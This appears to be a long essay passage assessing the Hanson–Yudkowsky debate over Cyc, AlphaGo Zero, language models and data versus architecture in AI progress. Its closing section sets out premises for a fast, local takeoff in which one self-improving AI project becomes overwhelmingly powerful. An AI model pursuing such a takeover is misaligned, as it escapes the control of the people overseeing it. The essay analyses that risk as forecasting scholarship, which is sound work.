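In *Using Prior Knowledge* (2000), Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues describe the practical difficulties of reusing somebody else's knowledge base. They had to understand it, extract the relevant part, translate it, reformulate it and merge it with their own. Each step caused problems, for which they proposed solutions. Hanson later expected AI projects to translate Cyc's knowledge into their own formats. The paper suggests that he was right to think this possible but may have underestimated how much work it would take.

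The second was Project Halo, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded. In 2003, teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each had a few months to encode about 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. Their systems then had to answer questions the teams hadn't seen and explain the answers in English, and chemists graded the results. All three systems did about as well as a middling human candidate, though Cycorp's scored the lowest.

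Cycorp started with by far the largest body of general knowledge but got no visible advantage from it on the chemistry exam. This is only weak evidence against Lenat's theory, because answering questions about reaction rates and acid strength depends on formulas and careful encoding of the syllabus, and hardly at all on everyday knowledge, such as that people die without food. A fairer test of common sense would have used questions that no syllabus covers.

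By the time of Halo, Cycorp was also trying to make Cyc collect knowledge from the web. In work its researchers published in 2005, the program turned an incomplete statement, such as one missing an organisation's founder, into a search-engine query. It translated the results into its formal language and discarded those that contradicted what it already had. A person then reviewed the rest. The researchers wrote that Cyc now had enough common sense to begin helping to expand its own knowledge, so they regarded this as a first instance of what Lenat had been promising.

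In 2006 they reported that about half of the resulting sentences were correct. At that rate, a conclusion that depends on two new facts has a 25% chance of having both right, and one that depends on five has about a 3% chance of having all of them right. The program could therefore suggest entries, but people had to check them before adding them.

Cycorp was also developing its own tests. *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* (Jarrold, 2001) described four kinds: challenge tests, regression tests to catch abilities that a change had broken, checks on the integrity of the knowledge base, and tests based on letting the program "ruminate". In 2015 Davis and Gary Marcus complained that several organisations had also evaluated Cyc privately without releasing the results. In 2016 Davis was still asking Cycorp to publish its evaluation methods and results.

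Liu wrote that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks. This seems to be true of standard problem sets on which rival programs publish comparable scores. But people outside Cycorp did test Cyc, along with competitors, under published conditions in Halo.

The most telling gap concerns the Winograd schema challenge, which Davis helped design. It consists of pairs of sentences like Lenat's own about the police and the demonstrators. Lenat spoke for years of such sentences as a test of real understanding, yet Liu found no score for Cyc on them. In 2016 Davis suggested that ruling out impossible readings of a text was an obvious task for Cyc to do well, and that success there would impress researchers even if the complete system didn't outperform any others. He also offered to let Cycorp choose its own task. He wrote that anyone who asked what interesting thing had been done with Cyc would get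 no good answer.

### Who used it

Researchers could try parts of Cyc without paying. Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free subset, from 2001, and licensed a larger version, ResearchCyc, to researchers. According to Davis, the last OpenCyc, of June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of them only statements of what kind of thing something is. ResearchCyc had 500,000 concepts and five million facts.

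Few people outside Cycorp took up the offer. Davis reported that AI researchers who needed knowledge about the world would "turn to anything but CYC", including Wikipedia, WordNet (a database of English words and the relations between them) and ConceptNet (a looser collection of common-sense statements). He compared them to mathematicians who ignore standard algebra software and try to extract formulas from Wikipedia articles instead. He thought researchers might be foolishly neglecting Cyc, or that it might be hard to use or not offer what they needed. He asked for a proper evaluation partly to find out which.

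Ease of use was certainly part of it. A 2010 study of ResearchCyc found more than 20,000 microtheories (Cyc's name for its contexts) in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. A trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new statement. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in early 2017, saying that people were mistaking the fragment for Cyc itself, and ResearchCyc closed about two years later.

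Paying customers were easier to find. Lenat said in 2005 that about half of Cycorp's revenue since 1996 had come from US government agencies. Much of the government work was for intelligence and defence. The terrorism database, for example, had entries on more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks and let analysts ask questions in carefully worded English. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported that Cyc had 15 million rules and that Goldman Sachs was using it to monitor the inner workings of the bank's technology.

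The best-documented commercial project was with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, which wanted to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example of a doctor's query: "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." A pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart. The system was meant to find the right patients and show the reasoning that led to each. For this, Cycorp's partner Lucid added medical knowledge to Cyc and built a new interface.

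Lenat later said that the hospital's project had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the hospital's queries were already in Cyc. This is the strongest number in favour of a shared store, but it comes from Lenat, whose company sold Cyc, and it doesn't show how much the old assertions contributed. A chain of reasoning about heart surgery may use many entries like "a surgeon is a person", which any medical database would get from a short list. Anonymous former employees have written online that much of what customers paid for came from specialised solutions that staff built by hand inside Cyc. Outsiders can't check their claim or Lenat's.

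Davis seems about right in inferring that Cyc's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for so long, but that it is hard to say what this means without knowing how they used Cyc. Cycorp survived for decades with a staff of roughly 50 to 200, which few companies from the expert-systems boom of the 1980s managed. After Lenat's death in 2023, Marcus, as quoted by the Hacker News user hu3, called Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation" and said that its biggest problem from an academic point of view was that it is proprietary.

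Cycorp was still advertising Cyc in 2025. Liu wrote to ask how large the knowledge base was, who ran the company and whether anyone had tested Cyc on public benchmarks, but got no reply.

### Hanson's statements

Hanson praised Cyc for a size and integration that no other project had matched. This was fair in 2008, if size means the number of general statements that people have written in an expressive logic. Cyc already had rivals by a simple count of facts. In 2007 researchers in Germany released YAGO, with about five million facts extracted by a program from Wikipedia and WordNet. But YAGO was mostly about particular people, places and things, and contained nothing like the rule about halves of peanut butter. Eight years after the debate, Davis still thought that no system competed with Cyc in any meaningful sense.

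"Integration" needs more qualification. Cyc's assertions shared one language and one hierarchy of concepts, unlike those in the scattered expert systems of the 1980s. But Lenat's team had given up on making the whole knowledge base consistent, and the 2010 study suggests that even experts found the contexts hard to keep organized.

Hanson also held that none of Cyc's choices had obviously been a serious mistake. This is defensible for the technical choices. The team reversed several of them: it abandoned the plan to work through encyclopedia articles, replaced frames with logic and removed the numbers showing how certain each assertion was. But nobody had tried such a project before, so having to rebuild parts of it isn't evidence of incompetence. Lenat wrote in 1995 that such changes are a necessary part of large projects, and that one mustn't avoid even fundamental ones if the system's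 future depends on them.

The secrecy is harder to excuse. Davis and Marcus later wrote that Cyc's developers had published astonishingly little in its first 15 years, a period that ended well before Hanson's post. By 2008 outsiders still couldn't tell what Cyc could do, and Pratt's short visit in 1994 remained one of the few independent looks at it. Hanson set secrecy aside along with the other complaints about Cyc. But it is especially important that other people can inspect and build on a project meant to become the common foundation for everyone else's AI. WordNet was free, and researchers used it widely. Secrecy is the one choice that Hanson should have recognised as a serious mistake from the evidence he had.

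Hanson's forecast that serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge has done worst. The evidence in 2008 was mixed. Teams in the DARPA programme had worked with prior knowledge of this kind, and ResearchCyc had been available for only a couple of years, but OpenCyc had been free for seven years without attracting much use. Cycorp has since withdrawn both versions, and Liu's search found no substantial application of either. He didn't give a date, so the forecast could still come true, but few people could now import Cyc even if they wanted to.

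### Yudkowsky's statements

Yudkowsky said that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning. This description was nearly right, and Lenat had said much the same in print. Originally each assertion had a numeric certainty factor, such as 0.99982. The staff knew only that these numbers should be high, and people building such systems tended to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable. Cyc kept numbers where somebody had real statistics. Elsewhere it relied on defaults, and the staff could add statements that one assertion was less likely than another.

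Yudkowsky's wording makes this sound like an oversight, which is unfair to Lenat. The complaint survives the correction, however, because a ranking leaves out information that a reasoner needs. Suppose one piece of evidence favours a conclusion and two others, independent of it and of each other, count against it. The favourable one is stronger than either of the others and multiplies the odds by 3. If each unfavourable one divides the odds by 2, the result is

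$$\frac{3}{2 \times 2} = 0.75,$$

so the conclusion has become less likely. If each divides the odds by only 1.5, the result is

$$\frac{3}{1.5 \times 1.5} \approx 1.33,$$

and the conclusion has become more likely. The ranking of the three is the same in both cases, so a program that has only the ranking can't tell them apart.

Lenat had good reasons to throw out invented numbers, but he didn't replace them with a method that could do this job. He did expect the most powerful systems to be hybrids of Cyc, decision theory and neural networks. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore stronger against the hope that Cyc would grow into a general AI than against Cyc as one component of a larger system.

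Critics were also right that Cyc couldn't sense or act in the ordinary sense of the words. It had no camera or arm, and Lenat had openly chosen this approach because he thought work on robots would only delay general AI. But Cyc did get some information that staff hadn't typed in. A 1995 prototype examined personnel records and could flag an employee who had apparently been hired before being born, or who was listed as their own emergency contact. In 2002 Cycorp had a tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks. These contacts with the world were narrow and far from what Yudkowsky meant by sensing, but it is an overstatement to say that Cyc had none.

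Davis's later findings give some support to Yudkowsky's comparison of Cyc to a dictionary program. The facts in OpenCyc were mostly taxonomic, and the few examples of Cyc's reasoning that Cycorp had published were mostly just as simple. Those examples combined facts about what kind of thing something is with restrictions on what can go with what, such as that only animals can eat. Much of that is close to what a good dictionary contains.

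But a dictionary can't be used to infer that an employee wasn't hired before birth. Nor can it correct a sentence Lenat described in 1995, in which Huck enjoys resting his bare toes on a warm wooden "sock". An ordinary spelling checker accepts "sock" because it is a word. Lenat's example had Cyc infer that the writer probably meant "dock", even though toes and socks are often mentioned together. Lenat chose the example, and nobody knows how often Cyc succeeded on sentences he hadn't chosen. Still, it shows that the comparison to a dictionary was wrong about the kind of program Cyc was. The comparison may have been roughly right about how useful most of Cyc's contents were to an outsider, but in 2008 neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else outside Cycorp had the evidence to judge that.

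The exchange began with the remark that Lenat was wasting his life. As a prediction that Cyc would not become a general AI, the remark looks right. The missed forecasts supported it in 2008, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc after 40 years. Davis wrote in 2016 that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that this opinion was common even among researchers in knowledge representation, the people most likely to sympathise.

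It is much less convincing as a verdict on how Lenat spent his time. Somebody had to find out what happens when a team writes down common sense on this scale, and Copeland called Cyc the most severe test yet of the idea that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols. Wolfram didn't think logic alone was enough, but he still regarded Cyc as a magnificent experiment. Yudkowsky would have preferred Lenat to continue with Eurisko, but Eurisko had stalled too, and nobody knows whether another two decades of work would have revived it.

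Cyc's value to others as an experiment depended on their seeing the results. Davis was sure that Cycorp's staff had learned an enormous amount about how to represent everyday knowledge and which approaches fail, and he estimated that an experienced team member could write up the essentials in months. But Cycorp had published no extensive description of Cyc since the 1990 book. If part of Lenat's work was wasted, it was this unpublished knowledge, which he could have published without giving up Cyc.

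## What Cyc and later learning systems show about the two views

Cyc never learned to teach itself, but this gives Yudkowsky only weak evidence against the bottleneck claim, that a lack of content mainly holds AI back.

### What Cyc could test

If the bottleneck claim is true, a system whose machinery stays the same should learn much faster once people give it much more content. Cyc's failure would refute the claim only if the knowledge base held real knowledge, enough of it, and in a form the system could learn from. Yudkowsky said that Cyc's symbols were empty and that its staff had therefore given it no real content. If he was right, Cyc did not test the claim. A defender of Lenat could reply that the content was real but there was too little of it, in which case Cyc's failure would not refute the claim either.

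Yudkowsky can't consistently call Cyc's knowledge fake and also cite Cyc as proof that AI has no great need of knowledge. He mostly avoided this mistake. In 2011 he correctly said that the idea of Cyc as a promising project had been "incrementally more and more falsified" each year, which is a claim about Cyc and not about how much knowledge AI needs.

The other excuse, that Cyc knew too little, is hard to reconcile with Lenat's later view that it knew enough to start learning on its own. If he was right, his plan has been tested and has failed. But Lenat claimed more than that AI lacks content. He also assumed that sentences in formal logic are a good way to supply it, that a team can type in enough of them, and that researchers already know how to build the learning methods. Cyc's failure suggests that at least one of these claims is false, but doesn't show which.

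If Cyc had succeeded, the result would also have been ambiguous, because the team kept adding reasoning modules along with the assertions, and nobody could have told which made the difference.

### How much the failure should count

A short calculation shows how far the failure should move somebody who began undecided. The numbers are invented, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky used any like them. Suppose the content view and the architecture view each start at 50%. The architecture view gives Cyc a 2% chance of growing into a system that learns for itself, and the content view gives it 30%. After Cyc fails, Bayes' theorem gives

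$$P(\text{content} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 42\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how confidently the content view predicted success:

| Chance of success on the content view | Content view after a failure | Content view after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 83% |
| 30% | 42% | 94% |
| 80% | 17% | 98% |

Hanson called Cyc a reasonable project and said nobody knew how it would turn out, which fits the first two rows. Lenat said he had begun with little chance of success, but the dates he later gave for when Cyc's learning would take off belong in the last row. So the failure should have reduced confidence in Lenat's version of the theory much more than in Hanson's.

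Giving Cyc a 30% chance of success is reasonable even for someone who is certain that content is the bottleneck. Suppose Cyc also needed the right format, enough assertions and good enough learning methods, and that it had an independent two-in-three chance of meeting each requirement. The chance of meeting all three is 8/27, or about 30%. After Cyc's failure, the chance that it fell short on any given requirement rises from 33% to 47%. Someone who believes that content is the bottleneck should therefore mainly lose confidence in Cyc's way of supplying it.

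Yudkowsky deserves only some credit for expecting Cyc to fail. Every attempt at general AI before 2008 had failed, so someone with no theory might also have given Cyc a 2% chance of success, as might someone who thought the computers of the time were far too slow. Cyc's failure doesn't favor the architecture view over the view that computers were too slow, and computing power turned out to matter a great deal.

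### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. The original AlphaGo had started from expert games and used two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both jobs and began by playing at random. In each position it looked ahead, using the network to choose which moves to examine. This search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search would choose and who would win. As the network improved, so did the search, and after three days the program was stronger than any human.

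Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to hinder rapid gains. He also stressed that within two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and that none of them had rewritten its own thinking methods. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

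Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He answered that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. Hanson's supporters could instead assume that the wider world is full of facts that are very hard to learn and that an AI can't quickly absorb from people. Yudkowsky proposed writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

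Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Architecture matters a lot in such tools, he argued, but people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, in which the mass of detail matters more. AlphaGo Zero was one more tool, and he didn't see how one more could be much evidence either way. Better evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are both broad and capable. The human brain is arguably one, and he expected artificial ones to provide more evidence once they existed.

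AlphaGo Zero needed content to play well, but the only content it got from humans was the rules of Go. Its network played terribly with random weights and improved over the three days by learning about the game. The program regenerated the content, as Yudkowsky had said in 2007 that a mind with real knowledge should be able to do. This was possible because the rules of Go are a perfect simulator, which determines what follows from each move and who has won, and nobody has a simulator like that for common sense or geography.

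Training AlphaGo Zero also took a great deal of computing power. The four specialised Google chips Yudkowsky mentioned were the hardware for playing a match. DeepMind reported 4.9 million training games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, a single machine would have needed about 12 years, so finishing in three days would have taken about 1,500 machines.

### Language models and Hanson's own standard

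The broad systems that Hanson was waiting for began to appear soon afterwards. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a text. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2, released the year before, but more than a hundred times as many weights. After seeing a few examples, it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums. Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero that much of the argument applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well, since a simple off-the-shelf design with plenty of computing power was beating more specialised programs.

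In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that, by his recollection, Hanson had thought nothing like GPT-3 should exist, because an AI would need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky said reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than even he had argued for.

By the standard that Hanson set in 2017, this counts in Yudkowsky's favor. One commenter at the time, who found Hanson's model more convincing, said he would change his mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The GPT series came close to showing this, if complexity means complexity of design. A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3, is a stack of similar layers, with no purpose-built module for French or arithmetic. Each layer combines information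 from each word with information from the words before it, then processes the result.

But besides its design, GPT-3 has 175 billion learned weights, and the mass of detail that Hanson expected could be in those weights instead of in the code. Most of that detail came from books and web pages that people had written. GPT-3 therefore depended on both things Hanson had stressed in 2011, vast content and computing power.

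Language models also support the premise that Lenat cared about most, that a system learns faster when it already knows a lot. Cyc was supposed to demonstrate this but never did. A transformer trained on a large part of the web can often learn a new task from three examples, whereas the same transformer with random weights learns practically nothing from them. Since the architecture is identical, the difference comes from what the trained model has already learned.

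Architecture, text and computing power are each useless without the other two. Cyc's inference engine couldn't have used a trillion words of raw text, and a transformer can't learn without text. GPT-3's training required about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2008 roughly ten years at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ a second. It makes more sense to ask how much the result improves when one ingredient improves and the others stay the same than to ask what share of the result belongs to each. Asking for shares is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

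### The 2023 scorecard

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn, treats the debate as a set of forecasts and scores them. To avoid cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only the debate book and looked for predictions that could be checked against strong evidence from the following 15 years. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether the outcome would have surprised someone with Hanson's views or someone with Yudkowsky's views more.

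1a3orn thought Yudkowsky was obviously right about Cyc, since the best current systems don't need Cyc's knowledge and can do far more than Cyc.

The evidence on computing power favors Hanson almost as strongly. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that ran on graphics chips so that it could be much bigger. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, an increase of about 65,000 times over eight years. Nobody has refuted Yudkowsky's estimate, because it was about a well-designed mind and nobody has built one. But people who believed it would have expected hardware to matter much less than it did.

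1a3orn declined to name a winner on human content. AlphaGo Zero favours Yudkowsky. But GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written, and Hanson comes out slightly ahead if language models matter more for general AI than game programs do. 1a3orn also wrote that later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 couldn't get started without human data. This is right about StarCraft II but wrong about Dota 2, which OpenAI's agents learned by playing against themselves, although programmers scripted some of their choices and rewarded them for useful steps along the way.

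1a3orn searched the book for the prediction that Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 to have made, and didn't find it clearly stated. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that an AI able to replace a human in one demanding job would be able to learn many others. That prediction is about breadth, and a system can be broad without being simple. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson on whether progress would come from a few big insights or many small ones, but thought the answer depends on how one reads the claim. Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better, though anyone who gives Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw.

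Many commenters disagreed. One imagined sending either modern chips or the papers that explain transformers back to 2008, and thought that people with only the papers would have made a lot of progress quickly and then had a reason to buy more hardware. Another attributed the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to at most two insights and a lot more computing power, rejecting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements. A third thought Yudkowsky came off better overall, despite his major mistake of dismissing large, simple neural networks. A later reviewer of the post compared forecasts that people still argue about after the event to astrology.

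1a3orn's two clearest verdicts seem right, but neither is about the bottleneck claim. The verdict on Cyc concerns one way of supplying content, and the verdict on computing power concerns a resource that is neither content nor architecture. 1a3orn left open the item closest to what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

### Where the gains came from

Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure what drives progress in language models. They usually measure gains by compute efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older one. Researchers have often called all such gains "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that this name is misleading, because much of the progress that added computing power doesn't explain comes from better training text.

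Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, came close to running the natural test of the bottleneck claim. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. With their largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

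The text improved mainly because people got better at choosing it. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for, about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words). The 2025 collection drew on a scrape of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the pages that help a model most. This is good evidence that content matters, but it supports Lenat's method much less, because hardly anyone wrote those pages for a machine to learn from. Even the 2019 collection has about 300 tokens for every assertion that Cyc accumulated in four decades.

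Patel and Han themselves warned against concluding that work on models had mattered little. Much of that work makes very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't detect. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, which have room for a lot of junk text.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied algorithmic improvements over a longer period. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time, and found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes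 words one at a time and keeps a running summary.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the training budgets of 2023, where the switch from LSTMs to early transformers would be worth a factor of 352. A second change was worth 3.7. It came from the discovery that developers should give their models more text instead of putting so much of the budget into making them bigger. Everything else together was worth about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply become amounts that add, the two big changes make up

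$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln(3360)} \approx 88\%$$

of the gain.

Two changes account for nearly all of the gain, and a long list of smaller improvements for very little, which seems to strongly support the few-insights claim. But the transformer shows most of its advantage only with enormous computing power. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20 times. That fits Hanson's remark that AI succeeds when cheap hardware lets people apply methods more vigorously, although he had old methods in mind and the transformer was new. The second insight was also largely just to train models on more text.

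The extrapolation is also very long, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Anson Ho, who reviewed this research in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, thought the result gave some support to the idea that gains grow with scale, but called the extrapolation heroic.

The two studies are compatible, although one seems to credit the text and the other the architecture. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the biggest architectural change of the period. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different collections of text, so they couldn't have found a large effect from better data. Together, the studies suggest that the transformer made a very large difference, and that better text has since helped more than further changes to the architecture,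 at least in small models.

Neither study estimates how much of the overall progress came from more computing power, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does. It combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper uses families of models that differ only in size to estimate how much extra computing power adds. On these figures, better algorithms and data account for the remaining 0.3 units or so a year, slightly more than half of the progress. But that remainder could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.5 units, so its share could range from less than a fifth to about nine tenths.

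In his review, Ho concluded that better data and a few changes that help at scale are both important, but that it was unclear whether either could account for the numbers. He noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. None of the estimates fully supports Hanson or Yudkowsky, but they make it hard to believe that architecture is unimportant or that a good architecture can currently do without human-written content.

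### Learning from less human data

Yudkowsky could still be right that a well-designed mind would need less data than a human does, even though today's language models need far more. A child hears something like a hundred million words by the early teens, while the largest models are trained on many trillions. So at least one architecture, the brain, learns language from a tiny fraction of the words, though it also learns by seeing and acting, and starts with structure that evolved over many generations.

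There has been less progress towards this than the rise in ability suggests. Patel (2026) wrote in *The sample efficiency black hole* that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. Developers seem mainly to have given them better and more varied data. In *Back to the future*, a Stanford lecture on data-efficient language models, Hashimoto also treated data as central to recent advances, and noted that simple algorithms with the right examples do much to teach a model to follow instructions.

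Training by trial and error can also depend on what a model has already learned from human writing. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model that improved greatly at mathematics by attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct answers, without being trained on worked solutions in that stage. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way but started from random weights, whereas DeepSeek started with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Millidge argued that such training works now partly because language models have become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A model with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

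Millidge also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more than they had from 2022 to 2024, including larger changes to architecture at the big laboratories and a new training method that was gaining ground. A system that reached today's level of ability after training on only as much text as a child encounters would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than Cyc's failures are.

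### Reading Cyc or reading the web

One small forecast from 2008 can now be settled. A commenter on the blog asked whether an AI in a fast takeoff would skip curated databases like Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Hanson thought AIs able to "parse and use" Cyc should be feasible well before AIs that could do the same with "random human writings". Another commenter was unwilling to assume this.

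Taken literally, Hanson's forecast had come true before he made it, since Cyc's own engine could parse and use the knowledge base and other programs could load OpenCyc. But Hanson was defending Cyc as something that serious AI projects would gain from using. In that sense the order was reversed, because language models learned from Wikipedia, books and the open web, and no leading system is known to have needed Cyc first.

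The forecast and Lenat's plan both assumed that a program must understand a text before it can learn from it. But during training, a language model predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts its weights slightly, so it can improve a little even from a sentence it mostly misinterprets. Over trillions of words, those small improvements matter more than clean notation. A current language model can probably interpret a page of Cyc's assertions too, but that ability would come from its earlier training on ordinary writing.

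## What each view implies for a fast, local takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Cyc because their views on it affected how likely they thought a fast, local takeoff was. Both expected machine intelligence to have an enormous effect, probably within a century. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, they disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

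### From content to shared growth

In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson needed only one sentence for his inference: if architecture is overrated, takeoffs based on architecture are less plausible. He added that Cyc had so little of common sense that it gave small hope of human-level AI soon, and that a system which only draws conclusions and asks questions could hardly be very dangerous. His larger conclusion, that many competitors would grow together, needs further premises, most of which come from his other posts:

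1. What a mind can do depends mainly on its content.
2. This content consists of a huge number of mostly small pieces, and each takes some effort to find.
3. Many people and firms own the pieces, and no single project can quickly collect or replace them.
4. The owners gain more from trading and copying than from working alone.

If all four are true, a project that works in isolation falls behind everyone else, however clever its design.

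Hanson's case against a fast, local takeoff drew partly on Engelbart's failure to take over anything. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He also argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 2011 he made the same point about programming languages. A language with many users improves faster because more people find things to fix, so an AI alone in a basement would need some other huge advantage to make up for its isolation.

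Hanson's comparison of minds to cities began as a parody of the takeoff scenario. By his rough figures, real estate in the New York area, including buildings, made up over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002, even though most of the city was laid out for older technology and nobody fully understood why it worked so well. He imagined geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a perfect city, charge trillions for the right to live there, spend the money on even better theories and finally build a war machine that enslaves everyone else. Nobody fears this, he wrote, because nobody believes such a theory exists. Starting from scratch helps only if the planner knows in advance which changes are good.

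The parody supports the second premise, but software is easier to copy than a city, which matters for the third. A planner in the desert can't copy eight million New Yorkers along with their jobs and habits. If one could, a moderately better street plan might be enough to beat New York. An AI project can easily copy programs and data, so one with a better design may be able to start with much of the content its rivals have.

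The content view also allows very fast growth. Lenat's whole plan was for knowledge to speed up learning, and in the earlier growth illustration, the store of knowledge grows exponentially once the system learns faster than people can type knowledge in. Hanson accepted this, saying in 2011 that growth could become very quick on a world scale and that the issue was how local it would be. The claim that content is the bottleneck is therefore a weak argument against a fast takeoff, and it is an argument against a local one only if the content has many owners.

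If Lenat had been right about the critical mass, and Cyc had begun to read and learn by itself around 1994, the result would have been a local takeoff driven by content. Cyc had one owner, so a small organisation in Texas would have had the only such system in the world. Its private knowledge base had taken a decade of work and other people's money to build. Competitors could have copied the idea at once, but they would have needed years to type in the assertions.

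Hanson thought the content of human heads would most likely get into computers through brain emulation, a computer model of a scanned brain that is useless until it is nearly right. If computing power were already cheap by then, the first successful team could run many fast copies, and Hanson said this scenario fitted many of Yudkowsky's concerns. He considered it relatively unlikely because he expected computing to be the last thing to become cheap enough.

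The third premise is weakest for published knowledge. Yudkowsky's imagined AI downloads what it needs from the internet, and single companies have already trained language models on a large share of what people have written. The premise is stronger for things that people don't publish, such as a factory's methods or a laboratory's failed experiments. Hanson's argument would be more convincing if it were about this kind of content, but Cyc's staff mostly weren't typing it in.

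### How many insights, and who has them

Yudkowsky's route to a takeoff also has several premises:

1. A small number of large insights separates existing AI from human-level AI.
2. One project finds the last of them before its rivals do.
3. The resulting system can find more improvements by itself.
4. Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, on average, and this continues for a long time.
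5. The improvements stay with the project that made them.

Hanson reconstructed the argument in a similar way in 2011 and pointed out that it requires the new AI to find insights more efficiently than the combined efforts of all the other research teams that share their results. He added that the speed of computers and the ease of editing code don't count towards this advantage, because every team has them.

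The first premise is that only a few major insights are missing. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed "about ten" more, each as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure the number wasn't one or a thousand, and he thought it probably wasn't a hundred. He had looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and compared what researchers understood with what they didn't, and he admitted that his estimate was intuitive.

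Yudkowsky gave a more concrete argument from the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. He took at least 90% of it to be junk, which leaves 75 megabytes or less to specify the whole body, including the brain. That limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be. But 75 megabytes is about as much text as 75 long engineering manuals, which could contain thousands of separate tricks. The size of the genome is therefore compatible with both ten insights and the mass of detail that Hanson expected.

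Later in the debate, Yudkowsky said that "one or two" discoveries would give an AI enough of an advantage to outcompete everyone else, which Hanson had said would take a lot of powerful ones. Yudkowsky wasn't revising his earlier figure of ten, which was for building a mind like a human's.

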